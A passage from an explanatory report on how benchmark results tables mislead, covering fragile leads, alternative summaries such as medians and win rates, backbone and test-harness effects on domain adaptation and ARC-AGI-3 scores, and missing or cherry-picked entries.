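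| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Over all ten leaderboards, 52% of the comparisons were fragile. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and datasets. Squaring the errors gives more weight to the datasets with the largest errors, and the fragility rate rises from 62% to 75%.

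On HELM MMLU, fragile comparisons were most common among the best models. They made up 53% of comparisons among the top ten models, 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. This isn't surprising, since the best models tend to have similar averages, but authors who claim the state of the art usually compare models in that group.

### How strict the checks are

Counting a lead as failed if it fails any one of three checks could make ordinary leads look bad. If the checks were independent and 20% of comparisons failed each one, 49% would fail at least one. But in Oh's results the failures overlap heavily. The combined failure rate is at most 11 percentage points above the rate for the strictest single check, and on TSFM-Bench with squared errors the two rates are equal.

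The thresholds help explain the overlap. If a method's leads are roughly normally distributed across many tasks, a win rate above 0.6 requires an effect size above 0.25, and a breakdown point above 0.2 requires one above 0.35. All three checks then set a minimum effect size, and the breakdown point sets the highest.

The effect size is the hardest of the three to interpret. Its denominator is the spread of the gaps across tasks, which combines real differences between tasks with noise in the scores. More data would shrink the spread if noise produced those gaps, but if DANN really is better on A→W and IM on A→D, the effect size will stay small however many runs and test images researchers use. Oh acknowledges that the checks can't distinguish a varied benchmark from a weak result.

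A large effect size doesn't guarantee a useful gain either. A method that scored 0.1 points higher on every pair would pass all three checks, because its gaps would have no spread. The effect size can also fail to reveal that a lead rests on a single task. If a method wins one of $k$ tasks and ties on the rest, its effect size is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is above 0.2 whenever there are fewer than 25 tasks.

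This probably explains the odd result for TabArena's regression tasks, where only 3% of leaders failed on effect size but 55% failed on breakdown point. The average effect size there was 0.28, about $1/\sqrt{13}$, with little variation between comparisons. Oh averaged prediction errors in each dataset's own units, so a dataset with large numbers can account for nearly the whole gap.

Oh defends the thresholds as lenient and notes that Bouthillier and colleagues used 0.75 where this study uses 0.6 for the win rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since theirs applies to paired runs and not to tasks. A better defence is that the results change little when the threshold moves. With a win-rate threshold of 0.5, the fragility rates range from 35% to 75%. (The main text says that they stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards, which contradicts the paper's own appendix.)

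Another objection is that unstable rankings only show that a benchmark has too few tasks. Oh replies that tasks in the same benchmark are correlated, and that adding more didn't help on HELM MMLU, where 30% of comparisons were fragile with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. The correlation argument is sound, as the shared domains of Office-31 illustrate, but the experiment only weakly supports it. More tasks give a better estimate of a method's win rate or effect size without making either larger, so the fragility rate needn't fall even if the tasks are independent. Extra tasks can still make it clearer which method has the higher average.

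A fragile lead can therefore be statistically significant. On HELM MMLU, 75% of the comparisons were significant under the Wilcoxon test and 39% were fragile, so at least 14% were both. A lead can also pass all three checks without being significant. This was true of at least a third of the comparisons on TabArena's eight multiclass tasks, where only 7% were significant. The checks describe how a lead is distributed over the tasks in the table, but they don't replace an estimate of uncertainty.

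### Other ways to summarize a row

Several other summaries can replace the mean. They disagree about DANN and IM:

| Summary on Office-31 | DANN | IM | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.7 | 86.3 | DANN |
| Median | 89.6 | 88.8 | DANN |
| Interquartile mean | 88.0 | 87.3 | DANN |
| Chance of winning one run on a random pair | 54% | 46% | DANN |
| Mean rank, these two methods only | 1.58 | 1.42 | IM |
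| Mean rank, all thirty rows | 11.4 | 11.4 | Tie |
| Lowest score | 71.8 | 72.1 | IM |
| Smallest gain over source-only | 0.3 | −1.0 | DANN |

### Ranks and win rates

The usual argument for ranks is that they remove differences of scale. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better. One task has scores from 10 to 15, and the other five have scores of 5 or less. The average orders the systems as the task with the largest scores does, while summing their ranks reverses that order.

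Colombo and colleagues would ideally use the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the tasks' own rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. It is hard to compute for many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks. In simulations with 20 tasks, reversing the true order on two to five tasks made the ranking by averages badly wrong. Ranking the systems on every test example and adding up the ranks reached the same error only after five to ten tasks were reversed. The simulation favours ranks somewhat, because the gaps between systems were usually wider on the reversed tasks than on the others. Ranks are also less necessary for Office-31, since every column is an accuracy.

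A method's win rate against all the others gives the same order as its mean rank. With $K$ methods in the table and ties counted as half a win, *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, derives the relation

$$\text{win rate}=1-\frac{\text{mean rank}-1}{K-1}.$$

*fev-bench* also shows that Elo-type scores, ratings fitted to the results of pairwise comparisons, produce the same order. TabArena's official leaderboard uses Elo ratings, but Oh ranked its models by average error, so the TabArena fragility rates don't describe the official ranking.

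Ranks ignore the size of a gap. DANN's 4.6-point lead on A→W counts as one win, and so does IM's 0.3-point lead on D→A. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. When only DANN and IM are compared, IM has the better mean rank. Musgrave and colleagues' table also includes MinEnt, which trains the network to make confident predictions on target images. MinEnt scores between the other two on A→W and W→A, where DANN is ahead, and above both or below both on the remaining pairs. Adding it therefore puts IM two places behind DANN on those two pairs, while IM stays only one place ahead on the pairs where it leads. The mean ranks become 1.92 for DANN and 2.08 for IM, so DANN now leads even though neither method's scores have changed.

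Zhang and Hardt trace this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory, by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. The theorem applies to any rule that can combine every possible set of task rankings into one ranking. If the rule places one model above another whenever every task does, and no single task always determines the result, then the order of two models must sometimes depend on how the tasks rank a third.

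They tested how much this matters on eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each benchmark, they searched for the selection of weaker models that would most change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half or more of the possible places. Authors can therefore affect a win-rate ranking by choosing which baselines to print, even if every score is correct. They can't affect a ranking by average this way, because adding a row doesn't change the other rows' averages.

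Win rates are also harder to manipulate by training on a benchmark's datasets. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a dataset takes the model to the top of that dataset's ranking. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed training on 22 tasks to rank first by win rate, 13 by mean score and 12 by median score. A huge gain on one task can make up for many small deficits in an average, but under the win rate it can't count for more than first place on that task. The same limit would reduce the benefit of tuning a method on one transfer pair, as Rahman and colleagues did with A→W.

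### Medians, trimmed means and worst cases

Reinforcement learning researchers often use the median score across games because one game can dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the Atari game *James Bond*. A score of 50 times the human level on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, which is nearly the mean of 1 that an algorithm would get by playing every game at human level.

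But the median depends only on the middle scores, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. The median is also imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues used 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 games and found that it would take about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement in the median and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is robust to outliers and needs fewer runs than the median. On Atari, however, some algorithms rank differently under the two measures, and Agarwal and colleagues consider it an open question which summary is best.

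The interquartile mean and the median do not remove the influence of A→W on the comparison between DANN and IM. Both discard extreme scores, which on Office-31 come from the easiest and hardest pairs, so A→W and A→D gain weight because they are of medium difficulty. DANN's lead grows from 0.38 points in the mean to 0.72 in the interquartile mean (calculated from the six printed scores, with the second- and fifth-ranked scores given half weight) and 0.85 in the median. To limit the effect of one unusual gap, a reader has to calculate the gap between the two methods on each pair and take the median of the six gaps, which is −0.15, slightly in IM's favour.

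Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, $P(A>B)$, which is the chance that a run of A beats a run of B, averaged over the tasks. It handles near-ties better than a count of wins, because a 0.3-point lead within the noise counts as little more than half a win. If the scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations that Musgrave and colleagues list, DANN's probability of improvement over IM is 54%. Like a win rate, it doesn't measure the size of a gain. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, many published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

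A user who can't tolerate a bad result may care most about the worst case. IM has the higher minimum, but both methods score lowest on D→A, so this comparison uses only one of the six columns. The 0.3-point gap there is also smaller than its standard error over five runs, about 0.5 points. For domain adaptation, a more useful worst case is the smallest gain over the source-only baseline, because it shows whether adaptation did any harm. DANN is ahead by this measure, because IM does worse than source-only on W→A.

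A summary is most needed when a benchmark has dozens of tasks. With only six pairs, authors can add a row showing their method's lead over the strongest baseline on each pair. Readers can then see which pairs produce the lead and weight the pairs to suit their own problem.

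## Do gains survive a change of backbone or test set-up?

A score in a results table belongs to a method on a particular backbone. If method A runs on Swin, a newer network, and method B on ResNet-50, the gap between their scores has two parts:

$$x_{A,\text{Swin}}-x_{B,\text{ResNet}}=(s_{\text{Swin}}-s_{\text{ResNet}})+(g_{A,\text{Swin}}-g_{B,\text{ResNet}}).$$

Here $s$ is the source-only accuracy of each backbone and $g$ is what adaptation adds to it. A reader can't tell from the two final scores alone how much of the gap comes from the methods. If the table has a source-only row for each backbone, the reader can subtract $s$ from each final score. But a method's gain can also change with the backbone, so A's gain on Swin doesn't show what A would add to ResNet-50. Comparing the methods therefore requires running both on the same network.

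### Five backbones in UDA-Bench

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the public code of several adaptation methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on source data alone. The accuracies varied considerably, even though nothing specific to adaptation was left. The code for MDD had a deeper classifier, the code for CDAN scored ten crops of each test image, and the code for AdaMatch altered the source images more heavily. The methods in a table can therefore have different baselines even if every row uses ResNet-50.

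The team then re-implemented the methods in one library and ran them on ResNet-50 and four newer networks. Swin and DeiT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. ConvNext is a modernised convolutional network, and ResMLP consists mainly of simple fully connected layers. All five have between 24 and 30 million parameters, except DeiT with 22 million, and all learned from the same ImageNet collection. These are their source-only accuracies on the target domain:

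| Transfer | ResNet-50 | ResMLP | ConvNext | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, real→clipart | 44.9 | 46.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 55.5 |
| Office-Home, Art→Product | 53.3 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 67.2 | 72.6 |
| CUB200, bird photographs→drawings | 52.6 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| GeoPlaces, USA→Asia | 36.1 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 42.5 |

On real→clipart, a task with 345 categories, Swin reached 55.5% without adaptation, while MemSAC, the best adaptation method on ResNet-50, reached 54.5%. The MemSAC figure comes from its own paper, so the one-point difference may be partly due to differences in protocol. One team measured both the Swin and ResNet-50 baselines, so differences in protocol between papers don't explain the 10.7-point gap between them.

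On Art→Product, replacing ResNet-50 with Swin raises the score by 19.2 points. In the re-run by Musgrave and colleagues, no adaptation method beat source-only training by more than 12.7 points on any Office-Home pair.

Kalluri and colleagues conclude that Swin is the most robust of the five networks to a change of domain. They measure robustness by the relative drop, the share of a network's source accuracy that it loses on the target, and Swin has the smallest drop on all four transfers. Part of this advantage comes from Swin's higher source accuracy. In percentage points, ResNet-50 loses slightly less than Swin on CUB200 (28.4 against 28.9), and ConvNext loses slightly less than Swin on GeoPlaces. Swin's higher target scores on those two datasets mostly reflect better recognition in general.

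### How much of the gain remains

On real→clipart, the best adaptation method improved on source-only training by a relative 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. On Art→Product, the best relative gain fell from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin. Kalluri and colleagues found the same tendency on CUB200 and on VisDA, a dataset of synthetic and real images. Kim and colleagues had already found it for older methods.

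A relative gain shrinks whenever the baseline rises, even if the method adds just as many points. Multiplying the percentages by the source-only scores above gives the approximate gain in points, and from that the share of the baseline's errors that adaptation removed:

| Best method's gain over source-only | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Real→clipart, relative gain | 20% | 7% |
| Real→clipart, points | 9.0 | 3.9 |
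| Real→clipart, share of errors removed | 16% | 9% |
| Art→Product, relative gain | 18% | 8% |
| Art→Product, points | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| Art→Product, share of errors removed | 21% | 21% |

On real→clipart, adaptation helps Swin less by every measure. On Art→Product, it adds fewer points for Swin but removes about a fifth of the errors on both backbones, so the method seems to work about as well as before, with fewer errors to correct. The gain in points is the better measure for a user who wants to know how many more images will get the right label, but for a researcher who wants to know whether the method still works, the share of errors removed is at least as informative.

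### Changes in the order of methods

The ranking also changed with the backbone. CDAN, an older and simpler method, had the best accuracy on real→clipart with Swin, ConvNext and DeiT, while MCC came first with ResMLP.

A table can mislead when its methods use different backbones. PMTrans, for example, uses a vision transformer but was originally compared with earlier methods on ResNet-50. When Kalluri and colleagues ran all of them on DeiT, PMTrans scored lower than CDAN on DomainNet and lower than DALN on CUB200.

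Some methods kept more of their gain than others. On CUB200, BSP improved on source-only by 20% with ResNet-50 and 12% with DeiT, while ILADA's gain fell from 15% to 3%. SAFN and MCD scored below source-only in most cases.

These rankings depend on settings that may not suit the newer networks. To limit computation, the team used each method's default hyperparameters, which most authors had chosen with ResNet-50. Even without a hyperparameter search, the backbone experiments took 18,640 GPU hours. The team also trained every network with the same optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and acknowledged that transformers might do better with another, such as Adam. Poor settings could explain part of the shrinkage, but they are less likely to explain Swin's strong baseline, because the source-only network was trained with the same optimiser.

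The team also kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the test set, out of 15 on DomainNet and 60 on Office-Home. This raises the scores of both the baselines and the methods, but it also makes every score depend partly on luck. The team doesn't mention repeated seeds when describing the backbone experiments, so small differences in the order of methods are weak evidence. The fall from about 9 points to 4 on real→clipart is harder to attribute to noise.

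In another of their experiments, cutting the unlabelled target data to a quarter usually lowered scores by less than one point on DomainNet and VisDA. Holding back 20% of the target images, as Musgrave and colleagues did in their re-runs, may therefore have done little harm, although Office-31 is far smaller than either of those datasets.

### The same network with different pretraining

Two backbones labelled "ResNet-50" can perform differently because they were pretrained on different data. Kalluri and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on a million labelled images each from ImageNet, Places-205 (scenes) and iNaturalist (living things). With no adaptation, switching from ImageNet to iNaturalist raised accuracy on the bird drawings from 50.2 to 58.8, and switching from ImageNet to Places-205 raised accuracy on GeoPlaces from 34.6 to 42.0. Both differences are larger than most published gains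 over an earlier method, but a table that names only the architecture wouldn't show which pretraining data was used.

This matters more for vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. A CLIP row and a ResNet-50 row differ in architecture and pretraining data. CLIP's pretraining images may also include drawings and clip art, so the target domain may not be new to the model. UDA-Bench left these backbones to later work, and adaptation papers now use them, as COSMO did on Office-Home in 2026. The results on Swin suggest that classical methods would add less to a stronger backbone of this kind, but they don't include one.

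### The backbones behind DomainBed's headline table

The headline table of DomainBed sets plain training against the best earlier result on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Plain training | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 0.8 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 | 1.2 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 | 1.5 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 | 2.0 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 for the last three datasets, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. The table doesn't give the backbone behind each earlier result. They suspect that the bigger network, heavier data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training digits all contributed to their lead.

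ResNet-50 could explain the whole lead on PACS and VLCS, but not the lead on Rotated MNIST, where the experiments used a small network. In UDA-Bench, switching from ResNet-50 to Swin added more than 6 points on every transfer, and a much smaller effect would be enough to account for a lead of 1.2 or 1.5 points.

An appendix lists a decade of earlier results in the same way. On PACS, the best average rose from 69.2 in a 2017 paper to 84.5 in a 2019 paper. The list has no column for the backbone, so a reader can't tell how much of that increase came from better networks.

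### Test set-ups for language models

Language model tables have the same problem with the test set-up, which includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and compute used to test a model. The number of attempts alone can change a score a great deal. A model that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. A harness, the software between the model and the game, passes on the game state and controls what the model can remember.

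In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the score was so low. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

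OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI got 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its own harness on the public games, where the model had already scored 5.5 points above its official result. That score is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Results*, though The Decoder covered it as a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5.

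### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort:

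| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The adapter's advantage didn't come from spending more, since at maximum reasoning effort the Standard run cost about $26,100 and the adapter run $17,300. Changing the reasoning effort moved the Standard score by up to 45 points but the adapter score by only 3, so the effect of one part of the set-up can depend on another.

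OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the 99.9% score in its opening. The same model scores 62.7% in the benchmark's own software, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, an apparent gain of 92 points. On the Standard harness, the gain is about 55 points, and the other 37 come from the change of harness.

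*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026, also with the Provider Adapter. Its score on the Standard harness was 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with the adapter.

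| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 swap ranks when the harness changes. The adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models, as in the W→D column of Office-31.

### Whether each system deserves its best set-up

OpenAI responded to the low official scores by recommending that researchers compare models with the settings that best match real use. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests the model under conditions that few customers will meet.

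The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also had reason to distrust custom software. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had built the strategy for the known game into the harness, and that strategy didn't transfer.

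That objection is strong against a harness written for particular games but much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the benchmark's semi-private games, not only on the public ones.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

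A shared set-up isn't automatically neutral either. An interface that discards reasoning costs more to a model that relies on it, just as a single optimiser for all five backbones in UDA-Bench may have cost the transformers more than ResNet-50. On the other hand, if developers choose their own set-ups, the one who spends most on tuning gains an advantage that has little to do with the model. Neither comparison can replace the other, because they answer different questions:

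| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Several methods on one backbone | Which method adds most to this network? |
| One method on several backbones | Does its gain carry over to other networks? |
| Each method on its best backbone | Which complete system should a user choose? |
| Several models in a shared harness | Which model does best with the same interface? |
| Each model in its developer's harness | What can a customer get from each product? |

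An author who claims a better adaptation method needs evidence on the first question, which a higher score for a complete system can't provide. A company choosing a product can reasonably go by the answer to the last question if it will use the same settings and can afford them.

### Grouped rows with a baseline for each backbone

A table can serve both purposes if each backbone's block of rows starts with the source-only accuracy and then lists each method's gain over it. The example rearranges results that Kalluri and colleagues reported as plain accuracies. Both blocks use ResNet-50, but with different pretraining, and bold marks the best entry in each.

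| Pretraining | Method | DomainNet | GeoPlaces | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Source-only | 41.5 | **34.6** | 50.2 |
| | ToAlign | +7.8 | −4.1 | +12.6 |
| | MemSAC | **+9.3** | −1.6 | **+12.7** |
| | MDD | +0.9 | −3.7 | +9.6 |
| | DALN | +6.1 | −7.7 | +11.3 |
| Places-205 | Source-only | 35.1 | **42.0** | 40.8 |
| | ToAlign | +3.4 | −7.1 | **+14.5** |
| | MemSAC | **+6.8** | −1.8 | +13.4 |
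| | MDD | −0.2 | −4.1 | +10.3 |
| | DALN | +4.1 | −5.7 | +9.9 |

The layout shows that all four methods do worse than no adaptation on GeoPlaces in both blocks, which is easy to miss among plain accuracies. MemSAC's score of 40.2 there with Places-205 pretraining would look like a gain of 5.6 points beside the ImageNet baseline of 34.6, but it is 1.8 points below the baseline in its own block. On CUB200, MDD scores below DALN with ImageNet pretraining and above it with Places-205 pretraining.

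The baseline should run on the same code as the methods, with their adaptation switched off, and be tuned as much as they are. Reporting its accuracy lets readers convert a gain in points into the share of errors removed, which matters when baseline accuracy differs widely between blocks. Authors who want to rank complete systems can add a column of final accuracies or a short table with each method on its best backbone.

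For language models, each block would hold the results from one harness, with columns for reasoning effort, tools, attempts and cost. A reference model tested in every harness would replace the source-only row. GPT-6 Astra could be the reference model for ARC Prize's two harnesses, though its near-perfect adapter score leaves almost no room for a later model to show a gain.

Comparisons of gains are noisier across blocks than within one. Suppose every score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two methods in the same block share a baseline, so its noise cancels and the gap between their gains has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The gap between gains in different blocks involves four scores and has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. Showing that a method's gain shrinks on a new backbone therefore takes about twice as many runs as showing that one method beats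 another on the same backbone.

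## What can be concluded when entries are missing?

A dash in a results table can mean that nobody tried the method on that task, or that somebody tried it and left out an unfavorable result. The reported scores support different conclusions in the two cases.

### Why a cell is empty

| Reason for the blank | Likely link to the missing score |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the method on the task | Weak, unless people avoided tasks that suit the method badly |
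| The original paper gives no score, and later authors copied its row | Depends on why the original authors left it out |
| The code or model isn't available | Weak |
| The run would cost too much | Indirect, because large models cost more and often score higher |
| The authors ran the method and left out a poor result | Strong |

Authors who copy a row from an earlier paper also copy its blanks. The dashes in DANN's row in the RTN paper probably reflect the early custom of testing on three pairs. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, note that entries can also be missing because a dataset is private or a task needs specialist knowledge.

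Public tables of language models are mostly blank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the cells. Popular models on popular benchmarks account for a disproportionate share of the scores. Many scores come from the models' own developers, who choose which ones to publish. (The paper puts that share at about half in one place and four-fifths in another.)

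Statisticians call a score $x$ missing at random if, given the visible entries, the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on $x$ itself:

$$\Pr(\text{missing}\mid\text{visible entries},\,x)=\Pr(\text{missing}\mid\text{visible entries}).$$

Blanks depend on release dates when developers skip an old benchmark for all their new models, and readers can look up those dates and allow for them. If authors instead drop a score because it is low, the score is missing not at random, and the blank is evidence that it was low.

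Suppose a new method matches its baseline on average, but its gain is normally distributed across datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the table includes only the datasets where the method wins, the printed gains average 1.6 points and the omitted ones average −1.6. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this selection, because every printed score could be exactly right. Authors could help readers by giving the reason for each blank.

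### Two blank cells in the DANN row

In the Office-31 table from Musgrave and colleagues, DANN averages 86.7 over six pairs. If its D→A and W→A cells were blank, its average over the other four would be 93.7. That is five points above the best six-pair average in the table, because D→A and W→A are the two hardest pairs.

A more careful reader could work out the lowest and highest averages that DANN might have. Across the thirty rows, scores range from 60.6 to 74.5 on D→A and from 63.6 to 76.1 on W→A. DANN's four visible scores add up to 374.9, so its six-pair average must lie between

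$$\frac{374.9+60.6+63.6}{6}=83.2\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{374.9+74.5+76.1}{6}=87.6.$$

Of the other 29 rows, two have averages above this interval, six have averages below it, and 21 fall inside it. DANN therefore can't be ranked against those 21 rows because two of its scores are missing. The interval also assumes that the missing scores would fall within the range of the printed rows. If they could be anything from 0 to 100, the interval would run from 62.5 to 95.8.

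### Omitted problems and an omitted rival

OpenAI reported a bound of this kind when it announced GPT-4.1 in 2025. It left out 23 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified because their solutions couldn't run on its infrastructure. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the rest. OpenAI added that the score would be 52.1% if the 23 counted as failures. If they all counted as successes, it would be 56.7%.

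Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that developers fairly often left out some of the benchmark's 500 problems. They used 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but all 500 for later Anthropic releases. Epoch AI excludes 16 problems from its own tests. Technical faults are a fairly innocent reason for leaving problems out, but scores on 477 and 500 problems still come from different tests.

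Small omissions matter more when scores are close. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the top three models in September 2026 at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Leaving out 23 problems creates a 4.6-point range of possible scores, nearly six times the gap between first and third place. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores are so high. OpenAI has also stopped using it, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes remaining faults in the benchmark's tests.

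A missing score for a competitor led to a public dispute in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. xAI published results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using a method called cons@64. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer counts. These are the scores given in Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*:

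| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | – |

LatestLY reports that an OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart left out the score in the last cell. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegations "completely wrong" and said xAI had used the same method as OpenAI. Tech Edition points out that OpenAI's earlier charts mainly compared its own models with one another.

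In the only column with all three scores, o3-mini comes first. Taking the most common of many answers usually raises a score, so the missing entry is probably between 86.6 and 100. It could therefore be above or below Grok 3's 93.3, and readers couldn't tell from the chart which model was better under the 64-answer method.

### Choosing datasets that suit a method

Authors can also leave out a whole column, and then readers don't see a dash. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately bad method for classifying time series, which discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest by Euclidean distance. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets that the researchers chose to show, but results on the full archive confirmed that it was a poor idea. Readers can rarely tell whether authors chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

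Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom the choice of datasets gives authors. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on a varied set of standard datasets (13 according to the text, 14 according to the table). They ranked the methods by a percentage error, first on all the datasets and then on smaller subsets. For each method, they looked for the subsets on which it ranked best.

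By choosing which four datasets to report, a number the paper describes as typical of published studies, an author could make six of the 13 methods (46%) look like the best and ten (77%) look like one of the top three. With three datasets, seven methods could look like the best and twelve like one of the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but an author could still put any of ten methods in the top three.

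Methods with uneven results benefit most from selective choice of datasets. TCN, a convolutional network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet an author could present it as the best method by choosing six datasets. The classical method ETS was much steadier and shared the best median rank with a network called NHITS.

Because the search covers all possible subsets, these percentages describe what a determined author could do. They don't show how often authors choose datasets this way, or how misleading an arbitrary choice would be. *Position* cites the study as showing that a "vast majority" of methods could claim superiority. With four datasets, most methods could claim a place in the top three, but the "vast majority" could not claim first place.

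Choosing which results to report gives authors less influence over the ranking when one method is well ahead. In Musgrave and colleagues' table, MCC-DANN has the best average on 18 of the 20 possible subsets of three of the six Office-31 pairs. It ties with BNM on one of the other two and loses to ATDOC-DANN on the other. STAR's opposite results on the digits and Office-Home suggest that choosing between datasets would have a larger effect.

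Maintainers of a benchmark collection can also change how models rank by updating it. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index when the index was updated shortly after the model's debut.

### Comparing methods on the cells they share

The simplest remedy is to compare two methods only on tasks where both have scores. If DANN's two cells were blank, comparing on the remaining four tasks would rank it correctly against 27 of the 29 other methods. It would wrongly rank above BNM and ATDOC-DANN, which do better on the two missing tasks.

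This remedy assumes that the hidden tasks wouldn't reverse the order. A reader can calculate how large a reversal would have to be. If method A leads by an average of $L$ points on $k$ shared tasks, and $m$ tasks are missing, B has the higher overall average only if it leads on the missing tasks by an average of more than

$$\frac{kL}{m}.$$

MCC-DANN leads DANN by an average of 2.0 points on the four visible pairs, so DANN would need an average lead of more than 4 points on the two hidden pairs to overtake it. That would require scores well above any in those columns. But DANN leads BNM by an average of only 0.25 points on the visible pairs, so BNM would overtake it with an average lead of just over 0.5 points on the hidden pairs. BNM's actual average lead there is 1.8 points.

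When a table compares many methods, few tasks may have scores for all of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reduced their collection to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 23.3% of the cells. Even in this reduced table, at most 42 models have scores on the same four benchmarks, and at most six have scores on the same 13. Comparing each pair of models on the tasks they share keeps more data but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

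### Filling in ranks

Himmi and colleagues fill in missing ranks instead of scores:

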